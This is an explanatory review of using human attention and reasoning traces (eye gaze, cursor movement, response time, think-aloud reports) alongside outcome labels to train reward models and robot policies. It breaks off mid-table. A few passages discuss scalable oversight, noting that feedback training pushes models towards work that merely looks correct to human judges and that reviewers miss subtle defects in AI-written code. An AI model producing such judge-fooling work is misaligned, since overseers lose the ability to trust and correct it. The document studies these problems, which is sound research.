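# Human attention and reasoning traces as training supervision: gaze, response time and think-aloud reports compared with outcome labels

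## What a final label leaves out

Most human supervision of AI models consists of verdicts. A radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour, or an annotator picks the better of two chatbot answers, and developers train a model on thousands of such verdicts. An *outcome label* is a person's final decision on one item, in the form of a class, a score or a choice. A *trace* is a record of the person's attention, timing, speech or physiology while they judge, read or demonstrate something. Traces come from eye trackers, mouse logs, clocks, microphones and heart-rate sensors. For about a decade, researchers have trained models on traces alongside labels, hoping that the way a person reaches a judgement holds information that the judgement lacks. Adding traces has improved the model in some experiments but made no difference or done harm in others.

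For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues collected preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. One prompt asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The first response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The second mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then goes off topic, claiming that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". The annotator was asked to pick the more helpful response and chose the second.

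With two options, that label carries at most one bit of information. A developer who has only the label cannot tell whether the annotator enjoyed the remark about weapons, found the marinade suggestion too thin, or stopped reading before the remark. Here the developer also has a mouse trace, because the annotator had to move the cursor over blurred text to uncover it. The cursor lingered on the weapon phrase, which more or less rules out that the annotator stopped reading before it. But people linger over what puzzles them as well as what they like, so the other two explanations remain possible.

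The label also doesn't show how close the decision was. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, the gap could be chance, but it led the researchers to fit and test their model only on the clear preferences. A plain choice between A and B would not have separated the two groups. Because the study separated them by asking how much better the chosen response was, traces need to be compared with that kind of question as well as with bare labels. But according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), although numerical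 ratings are more expressive than comparisons, people calibrate them poorly and agree on them less.

A final label also omits which parts of the text the annotator read. De Langis's annotators often decided before they reached the end, and they skipped more words in the response they went on to reject. Training still applies the verdict to the whole rejected response, including a last paragraph that may not have affected the decision.

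### From preference pairs to a trained model

The standard way to use preference pairs is to train a *reward model*, a model that learns from human judgements to give any response a score. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the chatbot itself, by reinforcement learning. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

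Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual reinforcement-learning goal of earning high reward without drifting far from the starting model. It shows that the best language model for any given reward has a known form, so one can work backwards from the language model to a reward. A response's implied reward depends on how much more probable the model now makes it than the starting model did. Putting that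 reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that works directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the steps are larger where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

Both methods take a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one as input. These data can show how strong a preference is only through how often people choose each response, as when 73 out of 100 choose A. But each item in the dataset that de Langis and colleagues drew their pairs from originally had a single annotator, so a reward model has to use verdicts on similar pairs to estimate how close each choice was.

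More votes would only partly help. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a choice as η + βΔ. Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful thought, β is the degree to which the rater notices that difference in practice, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If η is zero, two responses of nearly equal quality (Δ = 0.2) that raters inspect fully (β = 1) have log odds of 0.2, a split of about 55 to 45. Two responses that differ greatly (Δ = 4) in a way hardly anyone notices (β = 0.05) produce the same split. Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley-Terry reward model assigns both pairs the same small gap, and extra votes cannot distinguish them because votes depend only on the product of β and Δ. The second kind matters more for safety because it includes fluent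 responses with subtle, serious faults.

The confusion can even put responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three responses and C the worst, and raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's flaw stands out next to B while A's merits are hard to see. The majority picks the better response in every pair. Yet if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A, because B's lopsided win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Something similar may happen in real votes. In 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform on which people compare the responses of two models, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds was circular, meaning that no single scale of scores can reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would give about 2.5%. Pooling many people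 and many prompts could also create such circles, so the finding is consistent with the attention account but doesn't establish it.

An older laboratory experiment makes it possible to measure directly what a label leaves out. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew the true difference each time. Xing calculated that one choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference (which bar was closer and by how much), but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about size, which is small for any one trial but about 350 times as much as the choice carried. Judging bars is much simpler than judging chatbot responses, where a person may answer slowly just because the text is long.

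### Scarce and unreliable judgement

Getting more information from each human judgement matters more when good judgements are scarce. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems well when people lack the time or ability to check their work fully. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed the problem as using a limited oversight budget efficiently, with an office-cleaning robot as its example. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused on limited ability, framing the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

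Human reviewers are already short of time. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. They expect volume alone to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

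People may also lack the ability to label an item correctly. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or a model's statement deceptive. Committees of three, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, while Claude Sonnet, a current AI model, was right on 65.3%. The human judgements were still useful, because the committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and a perfect selector between the two would have reached 78.0%. But it was hard to tell when to trust the committees, and selection rules based on confidence ratings did no better on average than the stronger of the two sources. The researchers' platform also logged how long each judgement took, but those rules did not use this information.

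Training can make errors harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on human feedback pushes a model towards work that looks correct to human judges. The mistakes that remain will tend to be ones the judges miss, and the same judges would miss them again if asked for more labels. A trace might at least show that no judge looked at the relevant passage.

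### Kinds of trace

Gaze has the longest research history and the most exact vocabulary. A reader's eyes pause on one spot at a time, then jump quickly to another. The pauses are called *fixations*, and nearly all visual information comes in during them. The jumps are called *saccades*. A *regression* is a jump back to earlier text, and a *scanpath* is the whole sequence of fixations. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) sets out several figures that researchers compute from these for each word. Suppose a reader's eye lands on "weapon" for 250 milliseconds, jumps back to "mayonnaise" for 200, returns to "weapon" for 300 and then moves right.

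| Measure | Meaning | Value for "weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first pause on the word | 250 ms |
| Number of fixations | Count of separate pauses on the word | 2 |
| Total reading time | Summed duration of all fixations on the word | 550 ms |
| Go-past time | All fixation time from first landing on the word until the eye moves past it to the right, including time spent on earlier words | 750 ms |

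The total reading time is the same whether or not the reader looked back at "mayonnaise" in between, and only the go-past time includes that look.

Precise eye tracking needs special equipment and, usually, a person in a laboratory. Mouse movement is a cheaper substitute. De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people online, blurred the text, and used the time the cursor spent on each word as an estimate of gaze, discarding stops shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used *synthetic gaze*, which a model predicts from the text, instead of recording readers.

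*Response time*, the time from seeing a choice to making it, is the simplest trace, with one number per judgement. A *think-aloud report* is much richer, because it records what a person says while solving a problem. It differs from a *rationale*, which is the reasons or evidence a person gives for a label, usually after deciding. De Langis's annotators gave very brief rationales by picking a reason such as "More Concise" from a menu. Brain and body signals include electrical activity at the scalp, heart rate and breathing, which people produce without intending to communicate.

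These traces are not interchangeable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an AI coding agent while smart glasses tracked their eyes and a watch measured heart and breathing. Some of the agent's code contained defects that passed the supplied tests. When programmers missed such a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Gaze was unreliable. Across the whole group, programmers made fewer fixations per minute when they caught the defect, but those who caught one defect and missed another made more fixations per minute on the one they caught. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish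 catches from misses.

### Two meanings of "process"

Papers on this subject use the word "process" for two unrelated things. De Langis and colleagues use "reading processes" to mean what annotators do as they judge. In most work on language models, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), "process supervision" means feedback on each step of the model's reasoning, and a "process reward model" scores the model's intermediate steps. *Step supervision* is a clearer name for that practice. "Reasoning trace" is ambiguous in the same way, since AI researchers mostly use it for the text a model writes while working out an answer.

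Suppose a model works through an equation in five lines and makes a mistake in the third. A person who marks each line right or wrong is giving step supervision, which here means five judgements of the model's work instead of one. If the person marks only the final answer wrong while an eye tracker records them looking back at the third line twice, they provide one outcome label and a trace of their attention. Step supervision requires more judgements from the person and works best where someone can check the answer to each step, which, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), is often not possible in open-ended work by AI agents. Gaze tracking requires no extra judgements, but someone has to work out what the two looks back meant. Evidence that step supervision helps with mathematics is therefore not evidence that gaze does.

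### The comparison that matters

A trace of any kind is useful as supervision if adding it produces a better model than outcome labels alone, either for the same items or for the same cost. To compare on the same items, researchers train one model on labelled items and another on the same labelled items plus the traces, then test both on new items. A trace can reflect a person's thinking quite faithfully and still not improve the model, because the text and the label may already contain the information it would add.

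The comparison is stricter when both methods have to cost the same. In a trial of de Langis's interface, the main complaint was that uncovering text with a mouse slowed people down. If tracking makes each judgement take a quarter longer, 1,000 judgements with traces have to be more useful than 1,250 plain labels, and equipment and analysis cost extra. This objection mostly doesn't apply to response time, since annotation platforms typically record it already.

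## How a trace enters training, and how to tell whether it helped

A trace can enter training in at least five ways: as an extra input, as a target for the model's attention, as a weight on parts of the training data, as a cue shown to the deployed model, or as a filter on the labels. The choice matters because no one will be recording gaze once the model is deployed. Some routes need a trace, or a prediction of one, for every new item, while others need traces only during training.

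### Five routes

The most direct route is to give the model the trace alongside the text or image. In the reward models of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, a small trained network turns each word's reading measures into a vector as long as the word's own. The model either adds the two vectors or takes the gaze vectors as a separate sequence before the text. A model trained this way needs gaze data for every response it scores. Since reward models score many responses that no person reads, a gaze predictor has to generate synthetic data for each one.

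An *auxiliary loss* is an extra training objective added to the main one. Many image models divide a picture into patches and give each patch a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. A person's gaze can take the same form. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where people looked on a robot's camera feed while they steered the robot, then trained the robot's model to minimise

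loss = action loss + λ · Σⱼ Gⱼ · log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

The action loss measures how far the model's movements differ from the demonstrated ones. Gⱼ is the share of the person's gaze on patch j, and Sⱼ is the share of the model's attention there. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and increases as they become more different. λ sets the weight of this gaze term relative to the action loss. After training, the robot needs only its usual camera images, instruction and joint positions.

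Suppose a picture has four patches and the person divided their gaze equally between a patch showing a mug and one showing the hook it should hang on. A model that spreads its attention evenly over all four patches has a divergence of 0.69. A model that puts 97% on the mug and 1% on each of the other three has a divergence of 1.62, because it puts almost no attention on the hook. The formula therefore penalizes a model more for missing something the person looked at than for attending to something they didn't. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) gives a reason to want this asymmetry. People can keep track of things without looking at them, so gaze on a region suggests that it matters, but a lack of gaze doesn't show that it is irrelevant. The loss in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) likewise counts only regions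 that the demonstrator fixated.

Other formulas shape attention differently. *ChartGaze* (2025) compared several on a model that answers questions about charts. In its examples, KL divergence produced uniformly high attention along the axis and the tops of the bars, while a formula that stresses the most-viewed regions produced a map so narrow that it missed important points.

The gaze in an auxiliary loss can also be synthetic. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used the same KL loss with gaze predicted from the robot's video, so they needed no eye tracker at any stage. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2020) describes a hybrid for recognising actions in first-person video. The model predicts where the camera wearer is looking and uses the prediction to pick out parts of the picture. During training, a KL term pulls the prediction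 towards recorded gaze. Once deployed, the model uses its own predictions.

Weighting changes how much each example counts in training, without altering the model's inputs or attention. Examples normally count equally, but a developer can multiply each one's loss by its own weight, which is used only during training. A three-second verdict on two long responses might count a third as much as one that took a minute. Weights can also apply within an example. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) divided the single reward for a response among its words, giving larger portions to words with longer predicted reading times.

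A gaze trace can enter training as a cue drawn on the input image. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew a crosshair on a robot's camera images where the human operator was looking, and trained the robot on the marked images. At deployment, a separate, much smaller model estimates the gaze point from the last three frames and the instruction, and the system draws the crosshair there. Unlike an auxiliary loss, this gives the robot a new hint at every step. But the robot learns from true gaze and must then rely on predicted gaze, which was off by about 10 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A confident but wrong prediction would direct the robot to the wrong object.

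In the last route, a developer uses the trace only to discard labels, such as verdicts from annotators whose cursor never reached the second response, and the model never receives it. This is easy to add to an existing system and requires nothing extra at deployment. However, hard items also produce unusual traces, so a strict filter can remove the examples the model would have learned most from.

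### Privileged information

Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed a general theory of *privileged information*, meaning signals that are available only during training. Ordinary training data are pairs (x, y) of an item and its label. Privileged information makes them triplets (x, x*, y), but the trained model receives only x. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a biopsy image x, a label y for cancer or no cancer, and a pathologist's written report x*. Surgeons may need an answer during an operation, when there is no time to consult the pathologist, so the model has to use the image alone. A recording of the pathologist's gaze could replace the report as x*.

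The theory suggests that x* can reduce the number of labels needed, sometimes greatly. If one of the learner's available rules fits all n training labels perfectly, the guaranteed error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. If none does, the gap between the guaranteed error and the training error shrinks only as 1/√n. With 100,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.003, while 1/n reaches that value with only about 320 examples.

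Vapnik and Izmailov attribute the gap to the number of unknowns. They use the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. When the classes overlap, the method has to estimate both the boundary and a "slack" for each example, which measures how far that example falls short of the correct side, so there are more unknowns than labels. If a teacher supplied the slacks, the method would only have to estimate the boundary, and the fast rate would return.

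No real teacher knows the slacks, but a pathologist who reports "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin" has marked the image as one that a good rule might get wrong, so the learner need not distort its boundary to fit it. A long hesitation before a verdict could mark an image in the same way. The figure of 320 therefore applies to an ideal teacher, and the saving from a real trace depends on how easily the learner can work out the slacks from it.

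*On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) describes an algorithm that learns one rule for classifying items and a second, based on the privileged information x*, for deciding which training examples to ignore. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the capacities of the two sets of rules add up, where a set's capacity is the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) constructed a case in which two sets of capacity d combine into one of capacity 3d, rather than 2d. They also showed that this algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than ordinary training only if the rules for x* are about as simple as the rules for x, or simpler. Rules based on a single response time should meet that condition. Rules that a large network learns from a raw gaze recording with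 300 samples a second might not, although the recording could still help in practice.

Learning with privileged information is also closely related to weighting. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013) proved that suitable weights on the training examples can reproduce any solution of Vapnik's original algorithm, but that the algorithm can't reproduce some weighted solutions with any privileged signal. When they had a large separate set of labelled data for choosing the weights, weights learned without a privileged signal gave better results than the algorithm that had one. A trace used for weighting should therefore be compared with weights learned from extra labelled data.

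In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) used small simulations to show that the value of an extra signal depends heavily on what it contains. They trained a "teacher" model on the extra signal, x*, then trained a "student" on the ordinary input, x, to match the teacher's predicted probabilities. The student had 200 training examples with 50 features each.

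| What the teacher saw | Student trained on labels alone | Student trained by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The distance of each example from the true boundary, where the labels were noisy | 88% | 95% |
| A noise-free copy of each example | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that mattered, the same three throughout | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that mattered, a different three for each example | 55% | 56% |

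The distance from the boundary is like a trace that shows how close a decision was. The last row is more like gaze, because the place worth looking at changes from one picture to the next. In that row the teacher scored 96%, yet the student gained almost nothing. The student could learn only one fixed set of weights for the 50 features, so it couldn't use information that changed with each example. This shows that a very informative signal can still be useless to a particular learner. The result is a poor guide to gaze in modern models, though, because a network with attention can attend to different places in different images.

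More labels also reduce the benefit. In a test with handwritten digits, where the teacher model was given sharper images than the student model, learning from the teacher improved the student less as the number of labelled examples grew.

### What synthetic gaze can add

A gaze predictor computes its output from the text or image alone. Write X for the item, Y for its label and G for the gaze. The conditional mutual information I(Y; G | X) is the number of bits that G adds about Y for someone who already has X. If G = g(X) for some fixed predictor g, then

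I(Y; g(X) | X) = 0

The result is still zero if the predictor adds random noise that is unrelated to the label. Measured gaze can give a result above zero because it comes from the person who gave the label and can reflect what that person noticed, skipped or liked.

If 100 people compare the same two responses and 60 prefer the first, someone who has only the text can do no better than guess "first" every time, which is right for 60 people. If 50 of those 60 lingered on the first response's last paragraph, as did 10 of the other 40, then guessing "first" for those who lingered and "second" for the rest is right for 80 people. In this example, measured gaze adds 0.26 bits of information about each verdict. A model that predicts gaze from the text gives the same output for all 100 people, so it adds no information and the best guess is still right for only 60.

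Synthetic gaze can still improve a real model, because the equation describes what a perfect learner could extract from X, and a model trained on a few thousand labels is far from perfect. But any gain cannot come from information about how the annotator read the item.

One possible source is knowledge carried over from other people's reading. The predictors that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used had learned from recordings of readers, such as a corpus of 189 sentences read by 84 people, so they can add general information about reading to a preference dataset that lacks it. They can also add information unrelated to gaze. One of the two predictors started from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, so a reward model that uses that predictor's output draws partly on a second language model.

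Synthetic gaze may also help by directing a model towards features that are usually important. When Galliamov and colleagues averaged their predictor's scores by part of speech, verbs scored 0.27 and nouns 0.23, while determiners such as "the" scored 0.04 and the word "to" 0.01. Much of the predictor's contribution may therefore be distinguishing content words from grammatical ones, which ordinary software can do without eye-tracking data.

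Finally, the gain may come from extra parameters. The network that converts gaze into vectors has its own weights, which training can adjust to fit the labels even if the gaze data is uninformative. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a baseline with neither the gaze features nor this network, so their comparison can't show which of them produced the gain. This explanation doesn't apply to the loss that Pani and Yang used, since it adds no parameters to the model.

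### Controls

The simplest control replaces the trace with a random one, as Zhou and colleagues did by drawing the crosshair at random places. If the model improves just as much, the gain came from a side effect of the method, such as added noise or extra parameters. Shuffling real traces between items is a stricter control because it breaks only the link between trace and item, while keeping realistic values and general habits such as looking at the middle of a picture. When several people have judged the same item, researchers can also swap their traces. If that makes no difference, the model has learned about the item but not the individual judge, and synthetic gaze might have worked as well.

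A trace that works better than a random one may still be a proxy for something simpler, such as word length, word frequency or part of speech in text, or the centre of the picture or the position of the main object in images. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) notes that the driver in its experiment tended to look near the centre, and compares predicted gaze with a plain blob there. On unfamiliar tracks, the predicted map was much closer to real gaze by KL divergence, which was 61.5% lower than the blob's, but its correlation with real gaze was only 9.4% higher. These figures measure how well the maps match real gaze, not how well a model drives with them. *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (2019) made a more useful comparison by training networks with real gaze, predicted gaze and the central blob. This comparison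 also matters for Pani and colleagues' method, which uses a central target whenever it can't reliably transfer the operator's gaze from one camera to another. They report that real gaze was a better target than generic alternatives.

To match the gaze model's parameter count, the baseline needs the same added network, given constant or random numbers instead of gaze. This rules out the possibility that the gain came only from making the model slightly larger. The baseline should also get as many tuning runs as the gaze model. If a researcher tries six ways of adding gaze and compares the best one with a baseline trained once, they will often find a gain even if gaze doesn't help.

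None of these controls shows that traces are worth their cost. To test that, a researcher can train the label-only model on increasing amounts of data, see how many labels it needs to match the model with traces, and compare the cost of the extra labels with the cost of tracing. The cost of tracing varies by setting. The 12,000 robot demonstrations in *GazeAct* average about 30 seconds each, or 100 hours in all, and the eye tracker ran while the operators worked, after a short calibration at the start of each shift, so most of the extra cost is probably equipment and processing, which becomes cheaper per item as the dataset grows. Mouse tracking over blurred text delays every judgement, so its cost per item doesn't fall in the same way. Synthetic gaze costs almost nothing per item, so the simple heuristic is a harder baseline for it to beat than a larger set of labels.

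## What reading behaviour reveals about a person's judgement

A trace can help a model only if it contains information about the judgement. Researchers can test for this before training by checking whether people's gaze or cursor movements predict which option they choose, or how reliable the choice is. Predicting reliability is more useful for supervision, because a label doesn't show how sure the annotator was. Predicting the choice itself saves almost no effort, since the annotator can give it with one key press.

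### Predicting the choice

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, along with the prompts. They pressed a key for the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They spent slightly longer looking at the image they chose (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often (3.3 times against 2.9). A simple statistical model based on such measures predicted the choices of people outside its training data with 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Where a person looked last predicted their choice with 76% accuracy on its own, and adding the other measures did not improve accuracy.

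The last look predicts so well because of the *gaze cascade*, a shift of gaze towards the chosen option just before the response. People divided their gaze evenly between the two images until about a second before the key press, but by the time they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen one about 80% of the time. A steady rise from 50% to 80% over one second would give the chosen image up to 0.3 seconds of extra viewing, which is more than the whole difference of 0.17 seconds. The 68% model ignores where the last look fell, but its totals still include the rest of the cascade, so much of its accuracy may come from that final second. Papadopoulos and colleagues think it premature to train reward models on gaze without labels, partly because the cascade starts only a second before the person gives the label anyway.

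People comparing chatbot responses also return more often to the one they will choose. In PreferRead, a mouse-tracking dataset by de Langis and colleagues, three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs. The researchers counted a section as re-read if the annotator left it and later came back, ignoring visits of less than a second. Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials: the response they chose in 38.4%, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. When they re-read anything, they finished on the response they chose 74.0% of the time. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one, even though the rejected responses were shorter. De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators would rather confirm the quality of the response they prefer than check what is wrong with the other.

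Two eye-tracking studies of chatbot text seem to disagree about whether people look longer at better responses. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of responses from a pool of 360 prompts. Rejected responses had longer total reading times per word, longer first fixations and more fixations, each by about 0.2 standard deviations. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 38 students read pairs of texts that averaged 65 words each. The resulting dataset, GREAT, contained 487 readings of a pair after cleaning. The study compared quality scores from an existing dataset with three gaze measures and with the text's improbability under a language model.

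| Measure | Estimated chance of the top score, from the measure's lowest to highest values | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze time per pixel | Rises from 7% to 74% | 6.4% |
| Number of backward eye movements | Rises from 28% to 79% | 3.3% |
| Total fixation time | Falls from 68% to 30% | 1.3% |
| All three gaze measures | | 9.9% |
| Improbability of the text (no gaze) | Rises from 10% to 98% | 6.2% |
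| All four measures | | 11.9% |

These results are hard to interpret. Better texts got more gaze per pixel but less total fixation time. Differences in text length could explain this conflict, since one measure is a rate and the other a total, and the analysis did not control for length. He et al. had predicted that better texts would get less gaze per pixel, yet they count the opposite result as support. The 487 readings are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only 39 texts and each score belongs to a text rather than a reader. The analysis accounted for differences between readers and between the models that wrote the texts, but it treated repeated readings of the same text as independent evidence.

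Neither study's main analysis shows much about what the reader thought, because both used other people's verdicts. The readers' own ratings matched those verdicts 80% of the time in GREAT but only 58% in OASST-ETC, which is not far above chance. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran a gaze predictor on the same responses. Its synthetic reading times differed in the same direction, by 0.12 standard deviations, against 0.20 for the real ones. The predictor uses no information about the individual reader, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the texts. For example, the chosen responses were longer, and people may skim long responses, which would lower reading time per word.

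He and colleagues did use the readers' own ratings in a small reward-model test. They trained a small network on a frozen language model's representation of each text, with and without gaze measures. On strong preferences, which made up about 30% of the data, the best combination of gaze measures raised accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%, a difference of five or six pairs out of about 146. They tried four combinations, and two reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, but neither would after a standard correction for testing four. When they included weak preferences and ties, the best accuracy with the same kind of training was 51.7%, against 50.5% without gaze.

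### Predicting how reliable the choice is

Movement between the options seems to be a better sign of uncertainty than time spent on either one. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to separate high-confidence choices from the rest. Always guessing "uncertain" would have been right 55.0% of the time. Using response time raised accuracy to 58.1%, and using the number of times the gaze moved from one image to the other raised it to 66.1%. All the gaze measures together reached only 62.4%, apparently because most of them mainly reflected how long the trial lasted. Longer trials leave more time for switching, but people also switched at a higher rate when they were less confident, with 0.38 switches a second at low confidence, 0.34 at medium and 0.31 at high.

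The switching model's advantage over the response-time model is smaller when they are compared on pairs of choices. Given one confident and one uncertain choice picked at random, the switching model would correctly identify the confident one 70% of the time, and the response-time model 66%. Recording response time costs nothing, so a developer might reasonably use it instead.

The link between switching and doubt does appear in other tasks. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked 31 hungry people to choose between snacks and 32 others to compare the numbers of dots in two circles. In both experiments, people reported lower confidence in choices where they had switched their gaze more often.

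PreferRead tests reliability differently, by whether annotators agree with each other. Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, but going back and forth repeatedly between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. A single return may be a final check, while repeated returns suggest indecision. Annotators who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). The share of words they uncovered made no difference to agreement.

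These patterns are statistically clear across thousands of judgements, but too weak to show whether a particular verdict is reliable. The gap in the number of moves, for example, is about a seventh of a standard deviation. De Langis and colleagues propose flagging repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence and abnormally fast reading as a sign of poor quality. The second rule would have to flag only extremely fast reading, because faster readers agreed more on average. The first could also flag difficult pairs, which is the usual risk of filtering by traces.

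Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliability because two annotators who both skip the last paragraph can agree while missing the same mistake in it. The preferences in PreferRead have no independently known right answers, so they can't show whether skipping led anyone to a wrong verdict.

Confidence has a similar problem, and a developer who wants it can ask the reader to report it with one more key press. Gaze would be more valuable if it revealed errors that the reader had not noticed, and there is some evidence of this from ordinary reading. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* describes an experiment by Hutt and colleagues in which gaze features predicted comprehension errors and mind wandering. Similar evidence from people judging AI responses, where the correct verdict is known, would be much more informative about oversight than another correlation with confidence.

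### What a long look means

A long look at a phrase can reflect difficulty or surprise, as well as liking or puzzlement. Decades of reading research show that harder text produces longer fixations and more backward eye movements. Readers also tend to look longer at unexpected words, although in GREAT the correlation between a word's improbability and its fixation time was only 0.07. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for every phrase that people lingered on could therefore reward clumsy or bizarre writing.

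When people look longer at the option they choose, it may be because they like it or because they plan to choose it. *The Tell-Tale Look* describes a long dispute among psychologists over which explanation is right. The two are hard to separate when the task is to pick a favourite.

Sepulveda and colleagues asked people to choose the snack they wanted to eat in some trials and the snack they wanted to avoid in others. People looked longer at the snack they valued more when choosing what to eat, and at the one they valued less when choosing what to avoid. The same reversal occurred when they compared circles of dots. They looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked for the most, and at the one with fewer when asked for the fewest. Leaving out the last two looks of each trial did not change the result, so the final looks alone did not produce the pattern.

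Safety annotators often have to pick the more harmful of two responses, and they would probably look longer at that one. If a reward model had learned from helpfulness judgements that longer looks mean better responses, it would rate the more harmful response as better. The training data should at least record which question the annotator was answering.

Some of the gaze towards the chosen option may also come after the decision. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalysed several earlier snack experiments and proposed a model in which gaze has no effect on the choice. In this model, a person decides first, and their eyes move to the chosen snack faster than their hand can press the key, so the last look usually lands on that snack. Averaged over many trials, these sudden jumps look like a gradual cascade.

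If the eyes move to the chosen item once the decision is over, the shift should continue after the key press, and it did. Most people looked at the chosen snack more in the 200 milliseconds after the response than in the 200 milliseconds before it. This would also explain why Papadopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in the cascade between confident and uncertain choices, since the eyes would move after the decision however hard it was.

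The model does not explain why, in trials where people looked at one snack and then the other before choosing, a longer first look still made them more likely to choose the first snack. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a response reflects both the decision and its aftermath. Gaze from the aftermath is nearly useless for training because it repeats the label. Researchers who report that gaze improves a model could check whether the gain remains without the final second of gaze data.

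There is also some evidence that looking can change what people prefer. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment in which Shimojo and colleagues made people move their eyes to one of two faces more often, which shifted preferences towards that face by about 10%. Showing one face for longer without eye movement had no such effect. Others doubt that gaze normally shapes preferences. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* points out that the same gaze bias occurs in purely perceptual tasks and when people pick something they don't want. But if directing people's gaze can change their judgement even slightly, an annotation screen that controls what people look at to help explain their labels might also alter those labels.

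### Choosing an instrument

Eye-tracking error is usually given in degrees of visual angle. At 60 centimetres from a screen, one degree covers about one centimetre, roughly the width of a short word.

| Instrument | Typical error | Measurements per second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
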